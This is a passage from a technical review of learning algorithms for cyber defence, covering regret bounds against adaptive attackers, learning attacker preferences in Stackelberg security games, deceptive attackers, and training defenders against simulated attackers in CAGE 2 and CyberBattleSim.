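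In their proof, the attacker uses its memory to imitate a partially observable decision process. The defender and the attacker take turns determining the next state. On its turn, the attacker calculates how likely each observation would be in the imitated process, given the episode so far, and draws the next state from those probabilities. The defender sees this action, but it gives the defender only the next observation, not the hidden state of the imitated process, which the defender would need to know. Some partially observable processes take exponentially many episodes to learn.

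An attacker without memory can be almost as hard to learn. If it picks one of H simple policies at random before each episode, and the defender sees its actions but not which policy produced them, the defender's regret can be of order min(K, 2^H)/H. An intruder that picks one of 20 scripts at random each time fits this description, although the proof needs specially constructed scripts.

If the attacker instead reveals its whole policy after each episode, including what it would have done in situations that never arose, the defender can estimate how each of its own policies would have performed in that episode. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OP-EXP3, does this with a model of the network learned from past episodes, adding a bonus for transitions it has rarely seen. It then gives more weight to the policies that would have done well. Its regret against the best policy that depends only on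 the current state and step is of order √(H⁴S²AK), where A is now the number of pairs of defender and attacker actions. This bound holds even if the attacker's policies use memory.

Real defenders rarely get such feedback. A log of commands shows what an intruder did, but only a recovered script would show what it would have done otherwise. OP-EXP3 also has to evaluate every policy separately, and with five defender actions, 100 states and 20 steps, there are 5^2000 policies. Liu and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can achieve sublinear regret here unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, so this difficulty is probably unavoidable. Their result holds even if the defender knows the game in advance and the attacker picks from a small, known set of policies.

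Even full disclosure doesn't guarantee low regret if the benchmark policy can use memory too. Suppose both sides pick 0 or 1 at every step, and the defender scores only by matching the attacker's final pick. If the attacker picks at random, the defender scores half of the time. But when there are few episodes and the horizon is long, hardly any two episodes begin with the same sequence of picks. A policy chosen in hindsight can therefore identify each episode by its early picks and match the final one every time. The defender's regret is of order min(K, 2^H), even though it could not have learned to do better, because the benchmark has memorised random picks.

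### Attackers that react

None of these benchmarks accounts for deterrence. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a game between a police chief and drivers. When drivers speed, the chief's payoff is 0.19 with heavy inspection and 0.20 with light inspection. When they obey the limit, it is 0.70 with heavy inspection and 1 with light. Light inspection is better in both cases, so a learner that minimises ordinary regret settles on it. The drivers then always speed, and the chief receives 0.20 per round.

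For a driver, speeding is worth 1 under light inspection and nothing under heavy inspection, while obeying is always worth 0.8. If the chief commits to heavy inspection 20% of the time, speeding is worth 0.8 on average, the same as obeying. Assuming drivers then obey, the chief earns 0.94 per round. A chief who always inspects lightly has no ordinary regret but earns 0.74 less per round.

Policy regret includes this loss, because it lets the attacker respond to the alternative. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, extended it from one-step problems to Markov games. They describe the attacker by a rule f that turns the defender's policies so far, including the current one, into the attacker's next policy:

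Policy regret = max over μ of Σ [ V(μ, f(μ, …, μ)) − V(μₖ, f(μ₁, …, μₖ)) ]

How small the defender can make this depends on the rule f.

| What the attacker's response depends on | Policy regret over K episodes |
|---|---|
| All of the defender's past policies | In the worst case, proportional to K |
| The last m policies, by a rule that may change | In the worst case, exponential in the horizon |
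| The last m policies, by a fixed rule | In the worst case, of order min(K, A^(HS)) |
| The same, if the attacker is also "consistent" | At most of order √K |

As in one-step problems, an attacker with unlimited memory can make policy regret linear, in this case by punishing the defender in every later episode for its first policy. The lower bound for a changing response rule holds even if the attacker ignores the defender, for the same reason as in the lock. A fixed rule isn't enough for efficient learning either, because the attacker may respond to two nearly identical policies in unrelated ways. The defender then has to try all A^(HS) of its deterministic policies, about a trillion for 20 steps, two states and two actions. Revealing the attacker's policy after each episode doesn't help, because it shows only the response to the policy the defender just used.

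An attacker is *consistent* if its behaviour in a given state and step depends only on what the defender's policies prescribe in that state and step. Against a consistent attacker, the defender in the same small game has to learn 80 responses instead of a trillion. If the attacker also responds only to the current policy, the defender can use an algorithm by Nguyen-Tang and Arora. It keeps a range of plausible estimates for the network and for each response, and always uses the policy that looks best under the most favourable estimates. Its policy regret is of order √(H⁵SA²BK) once K is large. The algorithm requires that the defender can see the attacker's actions.

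When an attacker has a longer memory, its first few responses after a change of policy still reflect the old policy. The defender therefore runs each new policy for m − 1 episodes before collecting data, so every change uses up episodes. To do this, it must know an upper limit on m. The bound is again of order √K, but it also grows as some states become harder to reach. If the rarest relevant state comes up once in a million episodes, the main term is 1,000 times as large as it would be if that state always came up.

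Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for a self-interested attacker, since arbitrary responses would gain it nothing. This seems wrong for an attacker that plans ahead. An intruder who expects the defender to isolate the database at step 10 may choose a different target at step 1, even though the defence at step 1 is the same either way. Consistency rules this out, so it fits attackers that respond only to the defence at the current step.

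Two papers from 2026 relax other assumptions. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, deals with a defender that sees neither the full state nor the attacker's actions, and cites cybersecurity as a motivation. The algorithm uses one policy for a whole block of episodes and lets the blocks grow up to twice as long each time. It ends a block early if the data contradict the model that made the policy look good. With memory m, the policy regret is at most of order

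H √(β d K) + m H log K

where β reflects the remaining uncertainty about the model. The number d roughly counts how many policies the defender may have to try before its data predict the results of the rest. No algorithm can improve on √(dK) in general, even if the defender sees the full state and the attacker never changes.

Arora's result has two main conditions. What the defender observes over the next few steps must be enough to tell different models of the network apart, and a small change in the defender's policy must cause only a small change in the attacker's response. A perfectly rational attacker can break the second condition. In the earlier example with a database and a web server, it switches targets abruptly when the defender's probability of guarding the database passes 2/3. An attacker that plans ahead is still a problem, because the second condition compares only what the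 attacker expects the defender to do at the current step.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object to the limit on memory itself. Even if every player looks back only a few rounds, one unusual move can affect play indefinitely, because each response influences the next. Their benchmark lets the alternative policy react to the history of play and change over time. Without further restrictions, regret against this benchmark is linear in the worst case. They therefore require players to behave similarly after similar histories. Their algorithms also need further conditions, such as an opponent that changes slowly or access to a solver for hard optimisation problems. The work covers repeated games with a single state, so it doesn't yet apply to an intrusion that moves through a network.

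### How well the proofs describe real attackers

The attacker in the combination lock knows the defender's best policy, controls every transition and makes sure nothing before the final reward is informative. Real intruders have no such control, and they usually set off some alerts. The exponential bounds rule out an algorithm that learns quickly against every possible attacker, but they don't show how long it takes to learn against a particular one.

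Some attackers realistically have limited memory. Blocki and colleagues give the example of a hospital that audits how temporary staff use patient records. Each employee learns how strict the audits are, then leaves, and the replacement starts from nothing. They model this as an attacker that forgets everything after a fixed number of rounds. In the speeding game, suppose each tourist stays for seven days and stops speeding for good after seeing a heavy inspection. A chief who inspects heavily only on the first day of each stay earns an average of 0.96 per day if the tourist obeys the limit on that first day, and 0.88 if not. The chief can learn such a schedule without knowing the drivers' payoffs, but learning can be slow. Blocki and colleagues' bound on average regret falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds.

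Nguyen-Tang and Arora reject the more obvious model, in which the attacker always remembers the last k rounds, because such an attacker can use its own actions to remember older events. For example, it could repeat a certain probe every few rounds to keep an old event in memory. Their attacker can't do this, because it responds only to the defender's recent policies and not to its own past actions. Neither model describes a professional intruder who keeps notes.

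The upper bounds can be just as far from practice. If each of the eight machines in the office network can be clean, breached or fully controlled, the network has 6,561 states. The defender has 33 actions, four for each machine plus the option to wait. For a fixed attacker and 100 steps per episode, the √(H³SAK) bound guarantees an average regret of a tenth of the maximum return only after about 2 billion episodes, or 200 billion actions. Du and Kiekintveld's estimate for standard methods on this network was in the millions. The bound is so much larger partly because it treats all states as unrelated, so nothing the defender learns about one web server carries over to the other.

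## Learning an attacker's preferences from its choices

The exponential bounds for multi-step games arise because the attacker can behave almost arbitrarily. An attacker that makes one choice per encounter and always picks the option it values most is much easier to learn about.

The usual model is the Stackelberg security game introduced earlier. The defender has few guards and commits to a probability of covering each target. The attacker can learn these probabilities, for instance by watching patrols. Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service have based schedules on such models, according to *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019). The defender knows its own losses but not what each target is worth to the attacker.

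In the earlier game with a database and a web server, a guarded target is worth nothing to the attacker. The defender guards the database with probability w and the server otherwise. If the attacker hits the database at w = 1/2, the database must be worth at least as much to it as the server. If it then hits the server at w = 3/4, the database is worth at most three times as much. The value of w at which the attacker switches targets therefore lies between 1/2 and 3/4. Each further attack can halve this range, so ten attacks in all can locate the switching point to within a thousandth.

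Distinguishing a 5% breach rate from a 4% one took more than 13,000 attacks. This search is much faster because a rational attacker's choice has no noise and is informative even when the attack fails. The defender learns only the ratio of the two values, which is enough because doubling both would not change any choice.

### Mapping the attacker's responses

A *best-response region* is the set of commitments under which the attacker makes the same choice. Here there are two regions, with w below 2/3 and w above it. With three targets, the possible commitments of a single guard form a triangle, and straight borders divide it into regions. On a border, the attacker is indifferent between two targets. Once the defender knows the regions, it can work out its best commitment, which always lies at a corner of one of them if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. (A tiny change in the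 commitment is usually enough to make it do so.)

Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, give an algorithm that maps the regions in any one-step game of this kind:

1. The defender picks a random commitment outside the regions it has already mapped, and observes the response, say j. It provisionally assumes that the attacker would respond with j everywhere.
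2. It tests the corners of this provisional region, using commitments just inside them. If the response at some corner isn't j, a border must lie in between.
3. It finds a point on the border by repeatedly halving a line, does the same on other lines until it has enough points to fix the border, and cuts off everything beyond.
4. When every corner gives j, the region is complete, and the defender starts on the next one.

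With m defender actions, n attacker actions and payoffs of L bits each, this takes at most of order

n² ( m⁷L + C(m + n, m) )

responses, leaving out logarithmic factors. C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of m + n, and it limits how many corners a region can have. With ten actions on each side it is 184,756, and with 20 it is about 138 billion. The total is polynomial as long as one side has a fixed number of actions. Peng and colleagues had already proved in 2019 that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth when both numbers increase.

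Peng and colleagues also had an algorithm, but Bacchiocchi and colleagues found several problems with it. It assumes that the attacker breaks ties in whatever way the algorithm needs, and that no region is very small. It also draws random commitments with unlimited precision, so a search can start extremely close to a border and then take exponentially many steps. Bacchiocchi and colleagues draw from a grid instead. Their algorithm can fail if the point it draws falls exactly on a border. A finer grid makes this less likely but makes searches longer.

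### Finding the best commitment directly

Security games are easier than the general case because the payoff from an attack depends only on the target and how well the defender guards it. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that the best earlier method still needed on the order of n³L responses for n targets. Their algorithm, CLINCH, needs a number of responses that grows only slightly faster than n.

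CLINCH searches for the defender's best commitment without mapping the regions. A commitment is *conservative* if it uses no resources on targets that the attacker wouldn't choose anyway. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the defender's best conservative commitment also minimizes the attacker's payoff, even when the game is not zero-sum. The defender can therefore ignore its own losses during the search.

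Every attack then gives a lower limit on how much the best commitment protects the attacked target. If the attacker hits a target that is protected 30% of the time, the best commitment must protect that target at least 30% of the time. With less protection, the attacker could get a higher payoff than it gets now by attacking the same target, so the commitment would not be the one that minimizes the attacker's payoff.

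For a single guard who is always on duty, the search is simple enough to do by hand. The defender keeps a minimum for each target, starting at zero. It gives every target its minimum plus an equal share of whatever probability is left, and when the attacker hits a target, that target's current protection becomes its new minimum. Take three targets worth 6, 3 and 2 to the attacker when unguarded:

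| Attack | Protection of the three targets | Attacker's expected payoffs | Target hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4.00, 2.00, 1.33 | First |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.22, 0.22 | 2.67, 2.33, 1.56 | First |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.78, 2.56, 1.70 | Second |

The search converges on protection probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which limit the attacker's payoff to 2. With n targets, each attack multiplies the unassigned probability by 1 − 1/n, so for 100 targets, 459 attacks are enough to fix every target's protection to within one percentage point. The earlier bound has a factor of n³, which is a million for 100 targets.

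The comparison slightly overstates CLINCH's advantage, because the earlier method finds the exact optimum and CLINCH only approximates it. For an exact answer, Haghtalab and colleagues need on the order of n²L responses, still a factor of n fewer than the earlier method. The full algorithm also handles games with several guards and limits on where they can go. Its solution to these games may include wasted protection, which it removes with a further search for each target.

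There isn't much room for improvement, because no method can always succeed with fewer than about 100 responses. Each response identifies one of 100 targets, which provides less than seven bits of information, and specifying 100 independent probabilities to the nearest percentage point takes about 100 times as much.

A bigger problem in practice is that a response counts only if the attacker has noticed the latest change in the commitment before it strikes, and someone watching patrols may need weeks to tell 56% coverage from 52%. CLINCH also tolerates only tiny mistakes by the attacker. For 100 targets and a precision of one percentage point, the proof holds only if the attacker falls short of its best payoff by at most three millionths of the payoff range, even under the most favourable assumptions.

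### Several kinds of attacker

The results so far assume the same attacker each time. Bollini and colleagues study a defender that faces a random mix of attacker types with unknown payoffs and sees the attack but not the type. They prove that the defender's regret can grow exponentially with L, the number of bits that describe a payoff.

In the proof, the defender has three actions, so its commitments again form a triangle. Dividing each side into 1,024 parts splits the triangle into about a million small ones, one of which is the secret region. There are three equally common types of attacker and four possible attacks, one harmless and three harmful. The defender scores 1 for the harmless attack and 0 for any other. All three types choose the harmless attack if the defender's commitment is in the secret region; otherwise, each type chooses a different harmful one.

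If there were only one type of attacker, the defender could tell from each harmful attack which side of the region its current commitment was on, and would find the region within a few dozen attempts. With the three types, the same attack corresponds to a different side for each type, so the defender sees each harmful attack a third of the time at any commitment outside the region. It can only test one place after another. A commitment at a point where six small triangles meet tests all six at once, so checking the whole area takes about 175,000 rounds. Specifying the region's position with one more bit of precision quadruples that number.

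Bollini and colleagues conclude that low regret is unattainable with this feedback. Their theorem only concerns how long the losses can last, since a defender that eventually finds the region loses nothing afterwards. The game in the proof is also not a security game, where the defender's result would depend on both which target is attacked and how well it is guarded. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a mix of attackers can hide its preferences this completely in a security game.

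If the defender learns the attacker's type after each round, it can sort the responses by type and map each type's regions separately. The difficulty is to do this without spending too many rounds on bad commitments. Bollini and colleagues' algorithm works in stages, each with a tolerance ε that is half the previous one:

1. The defender holds one commitment for about 1/ε² rounds and counts the types. It ignores the rarest ones for now, because it would have to wait too long to see them respond.
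2. For each type that has newly become common enough, it maps the regions with Bacchiocchi and colleagues' algorithm. To get one response from a given type, it repeats a commitment until that type turns up.
3. It discards every commitment that the data show to be clearly worse than the best, by a margin proportional to ε, and uses only the rest in the next stage.

With K types, the regret per round in a later stage is at most on the order of Kε, so a stage of 1/ε² rounds adds regret on the order of K/ε. The last stage adds the most. After T rounds, ε has fallen to about 1/√T, and the total regret is on the order of K²√T plus a term that grows only logarithmically with T. No algorithm can achieve regret that grows more slowly than √T, even if it knows every type's payoffs in advance.

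That second term can be enormous because it grows exponentially with the number of defender actions. For three types, five defender actions and ten possible attacks, one factor in the bound on mapping time is 3⁶ × 10¹², or 729 trillion. As with the mapping algorithm for a single attacker, some growth of this kind is unavoidable. The defender must also identify the attacker's type correctly after every attack, which in a computer network would mean attributing every intrusion to the right kind of intruder.

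### Attackers that hide their preferences

All of these methods assume that the attacker's choices reflect its true preferences. An attacker that knows the defender is learning may do better by acting as if it had other preferences, in effect tampering with the defender's training data through its choice of targets alone.

Suppose one guard covers target A with probability p and target B otherwise. The defender loses 10 from an attack on an uncovered A, 4 from an attack on an uncovered B, and nothing from an attack on a covered target. The attacker values an uncovered A at 1 and an uncovered B at 6, so it expects 1 − p from attacking A and 6p from attacking B. It is indifferent at p = 1/7.

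With an honest attacker, the defender learns this and commits to p = 1/7, or slightly more. The attacker then chooses B, which is uncovered one time in seven. On average, the defender loses 4/7 (0.57) per round and the attacker gains 6/7 (0.86). With a lower p, the attacker would choose A and the defender would lose more than 8.5 per round. A higher p would leave B uncovered more often.

Now suppose the attacker poses as one who wants to do as much harm as possible. It acts as if A were worth 10 and B 4, so it hits A whenever 10(1 − p) > 4p, or p < 5/7. The defender concludes that p = 5/7 is best. The attacker then hits B, which fits its pretence because the attacker it imitates would be indifferent between the two targets. B is now uncovered five times in seven, so the defender's loss rises to 20/7, or 2.86, and the attacker's gain to 30/7, or 4.29.

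The attacker can't gain from exaggerating its interest in A any further. If it seemed to prefer A even at p = 0.8, the defender would rather let it attack A and lose only 2 than raise p until the attacker switched to B. To keep up the pretence, the attacker would have to attack A for a gain of 0.2.

At p = 5/7, the defender loses the same whichever target the attacker picks. This is the defender's minimax commitment, which Gan and colleagues call the maximin strategy. They prove that in any security game of this kind, an attacker free to imitate any preferences can do no better than to steer the defender to this commitment. If the commitment gives every target some protection but none full protection, every optimal lie leads the defender to it, and posing as the maximum-harm attacker is always one of those lies. The defender could have computed the commitment from its own losses before the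 first attack, so it has learned nothing. It also has no regret by the minimax benchmark used for Markov games.

Lying lowers the attacker's payoff while the defender is still learning. At p = 1/2, the attacker hits A for a gain of 0.5 when it could have gained 3 from B. Gan and colleagues leave out this phase because they consider it short compared with what follows. That seems fair in the example, since a single lie loses the attacker at most 4 and each later round brings it 3.43 more than honesty would. It would recover the losses from even ten lies within 12 rounds. However, the attacker must know the defender's losses to tell which preferences to imitate.

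Deception also works outside security games. An example in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) can be read as a game about a trap. The attacker can take some bait, which is worth 1 unless the defender has set the trap, or settle for a safe option worth 0.1. The defender scores 1 if it catches the attacker and 0 otherwise. Against an honest attacker, the defender sets the trap 90% of the time, which leaves the bait just attractive enough to take, and scores 0.9 on average. If the attacker acts as if the safe option were worth 0.99, the defender sets the trap only 1% of the time to keep the bait attractive. The attacker's average gain rises from 0.1 to 0.99, and the defender's average score falls to 0.01.

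Birmpas and colleagues show that checking an attacker's responses for consistency isn't enough to catch it lying. Real payoffs always produce regions with straight borders, but an attacker can produce them too by responding consistently with a complete set of false payoffs. It can efficiently compute false payoffs that lead the defender to the outcome the attacker wants, or as close to it as the attacker likes. The defender is guaranteed only its minimax value, because no lie can persuade it to accept less.

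### Making lies unprofitable

A naive defender always plays the commitment that looks optimal against the attacker it has apparently met. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender instead commit in advance to a rule for how it will respond to each attacker type it might learn about, and tell the attacker the rule.

In the example, the defender could announce that it will cover A with probability 0.70 if it seems to face the maximum-harm attacker. A real maximum-harm attacker would then hit A, where it expects 3.0, compared with 2.8 at B. An impostor would have to hit A too and would gain only 0.30, less than the 0.86 it gets by being honest. Against a real maximum-harm attacker, the defender loses 3.0 per round, slightly more than the minimum possible loss of 2.86.

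The adjustment has to depend on the apparent type. If the defender also lowered p by the same amount after an honest response, p would fall from 0.143 to 0.129, the attacker would switch to A, and the defender would lose 8.7. The rule also has to cover every possible lie. An attacker that acts as if A were worth 9.9 instead of 10 leads the defender to p = 0.712 and gains 4.27 by hitting B, almost as much as before.

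For a finite list of attacker types, Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds the best rule, under which no type on the list gains by lying. They score each rule by the defender's payoff as a fraction of what it would get if the attacker were honest, using the type for which this fraction is smallest. They don't score rules by the worst payoff itself because no rule beats the minimax value against an attacker that really does want to cause maximum harm, so believing every lie would score as well as any other rule.

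They tested this on random games, typically with 100 types. Ignoring deception did little damage when all the types were random, probably because few of them were worth imitating. It did a lot of damage when the list always included the maximum-harm type, while the best rule kept most of the payoff available against honest attackers, and sometimes nearly all of it. A defender may therefore lose little to deception if it can rule out maximum-harm attackers and anything close to them, but it would need to know a good deal about its attackers to do so.

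When the list of types is infinite or unknown, Gan and colleagues offer a heuristic based on *quantal response*, a model of imperfectly rational choice. The apparent attacker is usually indifferent between several targets at the commitment the defender has learned. The defender adjusts that commitment very slightly so that the apparent attacker prefers one of these targets, picked at random with higher odds for those where an attack does the defender less harm. An honest attacker doesn't mind, but an impostor can no longer count on being able to attack the target it wants.

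The heuristic did well in most of the random games, but it doesn't stop the attacker from gaining by deception in the two-target example. At p = 5/7 the defender loses the same amount whichever target is attacked, so the heuristic steers the attacker towards each target half the time. The impostor gains 4.29 at B and 0.29 at A, or 2.29 on average, which is still far more than the 0.86 it would gain by being honest.

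Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps up its feigned preferences forever and cares only about the long run. Haghtalab and colleagues suppose instead that the attacker discounts the future, with each round of delay multiplying a payoff's weight by γ, as in a Markov decision process. The discount may reflect impatience, or the chance that the attacker won't be present in the next round. The defender can then discourage lies by reacting slowly.

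At p = 1/2 in the example, a lie lowers the attacker's payoff by 2.5. Suppose this one lie secured the extra 3.43 in every round starting D rounds later. That gain would be worth 3.43 γ^D / (1 − γ) to the attacker. The lie becomes unprofitable once D reaches 25 rounds if γ = 0.9, or 490 rounds if γ = 0.99.

Delay can't prevent every lie. At p = 0.15, close to the honest switching point, a lie costs the attacker only 0.05. The learning method therefore has to cope with small lies, and this is why CLINCH's tolerance for mistakes matters. Whenever the attacker hits a target, the defender sets the new minimum slightly below that target's current protection, in case the response was a lie. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a delay of

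D = ln( 1 / ((1 − γ)ε) ) / (1 − γ)

rounds ensures that no lie that costs the attacker more than ε is worthwhile.

Waiting D rounds after every response would waste a lot of time, so Haghtalab and colleagues use the rounds in between. The defender makes one exploratory commitment, plays the best commitment found so far for the next D rounds, and only then acts on the response to the exploratory one. The regret over T rounds is of order n( log T + 1/(1 − γ) ), leaving out further logarithmic factors. As written, the algorithm starts with every target unprotected and returns to this between exploratory rounds until the first stage of the search ends. The regret bound allows for this, but a real defender should start from its minimax commitment, which requires no knowledge of the attacker and doesn't affect the proof.

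The delays are long even for a moderately patient attacker. With γ = 0.99, 100 targets and a final precision of one percentage point, D is about 1,700 rounds, or nearly six months at ten attacks a day. A search with several hundred such steps would take well over a century, although the commitment in use would improve during that time.

If the defender doesn't know γ, it can't choose the delay directly, but it can run several copies of the search in parallel, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Each copy keeps a range of plausible values for every target's protection. A patient attacker can mislead the copies with short delays, so when the ranges conflict, the defender drops those with shorter delays first and relies on the rest. This raises the regret bound by roughly a factor of log T. The method still assumes that the attacker discounts the future at a fixed rate. The necessary delay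 grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no finite delay is enough against an attacker that values future rewards as much as immediate ones.

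## Training against substitute attackers in simulators

A defender may never meet enough real attackers to learn by the methods described so far. Designers therefore usually build a simulator, write or train substitute attackers for it, and let the defender practise against them for millions of steps before it faces a real intruder.

Real software is too slow for this much training. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites a virtualised network with only a few hosts on which one episode took 20 to 30 minutes. At that rate, a million episodes on one copy of the network would take 38 to 57 years.

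Sample efficiency matters less in a simulator, because a wasted episode uses only computing time. The difficulty is instead in specifying the simulated attackers. Someone has to decide which actions they can take, how often each action succeeds and which alerts it sets off, and these choices shape what the defender learns.

### Drawing scripted attackers at random

In *attacker randomisation*, the designer writes several attackers, and the simulator picks one at random for each episode without revealing which. If attacker νᵢ comes up with probability pᵢ, the defender looks for the policy μ that maximises its average return:

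Σ pᵢ V(μ, νᵢ)

Wolk and colleagues used this method in the second CAGE Challenge, a 2022 competition to defend a simulated network of 13 machines. The attacker starts on a user's machine and tries to get through a group of enterprise servers to an operational server and disrupt it. The organisers supplied two active attackers. BLine has prior knowledge of the network and goes straight for the operational server. Meander has to explore, and it takes over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next. The defender can inspect machines, remove malicious software, restore a machine to a clean state or plant decoys. Its score is a sum of penalties, so the best possible score is 0.

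The defenders were neural networks trained with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard method that repeatedly adjusts a policy in small steps to favour actions that did better than expected.

The probabilities pᵢ affect what the defender learns. One of Wolk and colleagues' six defenders trained much more often against Meander than against BLine. In episodes of 100 steps, it had the best score of the six against Meander (−18.2) and the worst against BLine (−19.8, compared with −11.5 for the best).

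Scripted attackers can put more knowledge of the attacker into the simulator than the other three methods described here, because each script is a complete plan of attack. This helps if real intruders follow similar plans. Otherwise, the defender may learn patterns in the scripts instead of the weaknesses of the network.

### Self-play

In *self-play*, the attacker learns too. The simplest version trains the defender against a fixed attacker, then trains the attacker against the new defender, and repeats. The designer specifies only the attacker's possible actions, what it can observe and its reward, instead of writing a plan of attack.

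This loop may never settle. Suppose again that each of two defences stops exactly the attacks that the other misses. The attacker learns to exploit the current defence, the defender switches to the other one, the attacker switches too, and soon both are back where they started. A common remedy is to train each side against a mix of the other's past versions. In a one-step zero-sum game, if both sides always play a best response to the other's average past behaviour, these averages approach minimax strategies. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks in long episodes. Wolk and colleagues note that an earlier study of network defence used self-play with a pool of past opponents and still struggled to converge against a changing attacker.

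Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, made it possible to train a defender against a substitute attacker in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of an intruder moving through a company network. Both sides can learn, but each chooses from a fixed list of actions. The attacker can therefore discover new sequences of those actions, but not an action the designer left out, such as telephoning an employee and asking for a password.

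### The double-oracle loop

The *double-oracle* loop avoids going round in circles by calculating how each side should mix its policies. It keeps a short list of policies for each side and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate V(μ, ν) for every pair of policies on the two lists.
2. Solve this small game to find each side's minimax mix of its listed policies.
3. Train a new attacker against the defender's mix and a new defender against the attacker's mix.
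4. Add each new policy to its side's list if it does better than that side's current mix. If neither does, stop.

In a simple one-step game, the defender can guard one of three machines. If the attacker hits an unguarded machine, the defender loses 6 for the database, 4 for the web server and 1 for the print server. Both lists start with the database alone. The attacker's best response to a guarded database is to hit the web server, so the attacker adds that option. The defender then adds guarding the web server. With two options on each side, the defender does best to guard the database 60% of the time and the web server 40%, which limits its average loss to 2.4 whichever of the two the attacker picks. The print server is always unguarded, but hitting it would gain the attacker only 1, so the loop stops.

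If the designer forgot a backup server worth 5, the loop would still give the same answer, and a real attacker could gain 5 every time by hitting that server. A defender that knew about all four machines could limit its average loss to about 3.2.

In a multi-step game, finding a best response takes a whole training run. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* used 1.25 million steps to train an attacker for the CAGE 2 network. If each side trained for that long in every round, ten rounds of the loop would take 25 million steps, or about four years at the office network's five seconds per step. In the worst case, the loop has to add every policy in the game before it stops.

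Training the substitute attacker can also stop too early. If a training run fails to find a good attack, the result looks the same as if no good attack existed.

### Meta-learning

*Meta-learning* assumes that the real attacker will differ from the simulated ones, and trains the defender to adapt quickly. In one common version, θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the defender's neural network and μ(θ) for the policy they produce. The defender plays a few episodes against attacker νᵢ and takes one learning step of size α:

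θᵢ = θ + α ∇V(μ(θ), νᵢ)

where the gradient ∇V is the direction of change that raises the return fastest. Training then searches for the starting point θ with the best average return after this step:

max over θ of Σ pᵢ V(μ(θᵢ), νᵢ)

Attacker randomisation would produce the starting policy that does best without further training. Meta-learning may produce one that is easy to improve but does worse at first, which would leave the defender weaker in its first few episodes against a real intruder.

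In another version, the neural network has a memory that carries over from one episode to the next, so the defender can adapt without changing θ. Suppose one kind of simulated attacker gives up after meeting a decoy 80% of the time and another kind only 20% of the time. If an unknown attacker gives up after meeting a decoy in three episodes in a row, the odds that it is the first kind rise by a factor of 4³, or 64. By comparison, learning from scratch can take thousands of episodes.

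The defender can adapt this fast only because it learned beforehand which two kinds of attacker to expect. If the real attacker is neither kind, three early exits will still make the defender confident that it faces the first kind.

A team from Cardiff University won the CAGE 2 competition with a simple hand-built form of this idea. The team trained one policy against BLine and another against Meander, and used a fixed rule to choose between them during the episode.

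### Tests on attackers absent from training

Wolk and colleagues tested their defenders against a new attacker, RandomMeander, that none of the defenders had encountered. The Meander attacker doesn't return to a machine it has already taken, even if the defender has since cleaned it. RandomMeander picks any known machine at random, so it wastes many turns on machines it already controls but sometimes retakes one it has lost. Each defender played 1,000 episodes of 100 steps against RandomMeander.

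| Defender | Score against Meander | Score against RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −972 | −794 |
| Only restores machines, by a fixed rule | −193 | −175 |
| Single learned policy | −22.8 | −37.5 |
| Vote of 37 learned policies | −19.5 | −26.8 |
| Learned policy that picks an action, then a machine | −57.9 | −42.1 |

The two untrained defenders scored better against RandomMeander than against Meander, which shows that RandomMeander is the weaker attacker. But five of the six trained defenders did worse against it, by 11% to 65%. The sixth had the worst score against Meander, and Wolk and colleagues suggest that it was less closely fitted to the attackers in training. All six still did far better than the fixed rule, so most of what they had learned carried over to RandomMeander.

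Changes to the network reduced the defenders' performance more. When Wolk and colleagues swapped two enterprise servers but kept the same attackers, the total penalty for 37 policies voting together rose from 57 to 172. Each input to the neural networks described one particular machine, so the defenders had learned separate facts about each machine and applied them to the wrong one after the swap. The defenders also planted decoys that didn't suit the operating system.

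A *graph neural network* avoids this problem by applying the same calculation to every machine and its connections. King, Bowman and Huang (2025) conclude in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* that their defender can protect networks it was not trained on against attackers with novel behaviour.

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense* is a harder test of that claim. It trained new attackers specifically to beat two finished defenders, the competition winner and King and colleagues' graph-based one. Some of these attackers could also use new attacks, flooding machines with traffic or breaking in by a stealthy method that monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. Each attacker trained for 12,500 episodes, and the researchers kept the best of four training runs.

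They also compared two ways of rewarding the attacker during training. The standard reward is based on the defender's penalties. The other uses a *behaviour tree*, a diagram that breaks the attack into stages, and gives the attacker points for progressing through them. The stages are flooding at least three machines (where flooding is possible), breaking into an enterprise server, reaching the operational server and continuing to disrupt it. The table shows the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the operational server.

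| Defender | Attacker's capabilities | Standard reward | Staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | Original | 3% | 66% |
| | With flooding | 4% | 61% |
| | With stealth | 7% | 72% |
| | With both | 24% | 67% |
| Graph-based | Original | 0% | 0% |
| | With flooding | 0% | 43% |
| | With stealth | 14% | 71% |
| | With both | 15% | 63% |

BLine and Meander never disrupted the server at all.

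The study is mainly about new capabilities, but an attacker limited to the original actions still beat the competition winner. It disrupted the server two-thirds of the time by using those actions differently from the scripted attackers BLine and Meander. The winner's fixed rule could only choose between two policies, each trained against one of those scripts.

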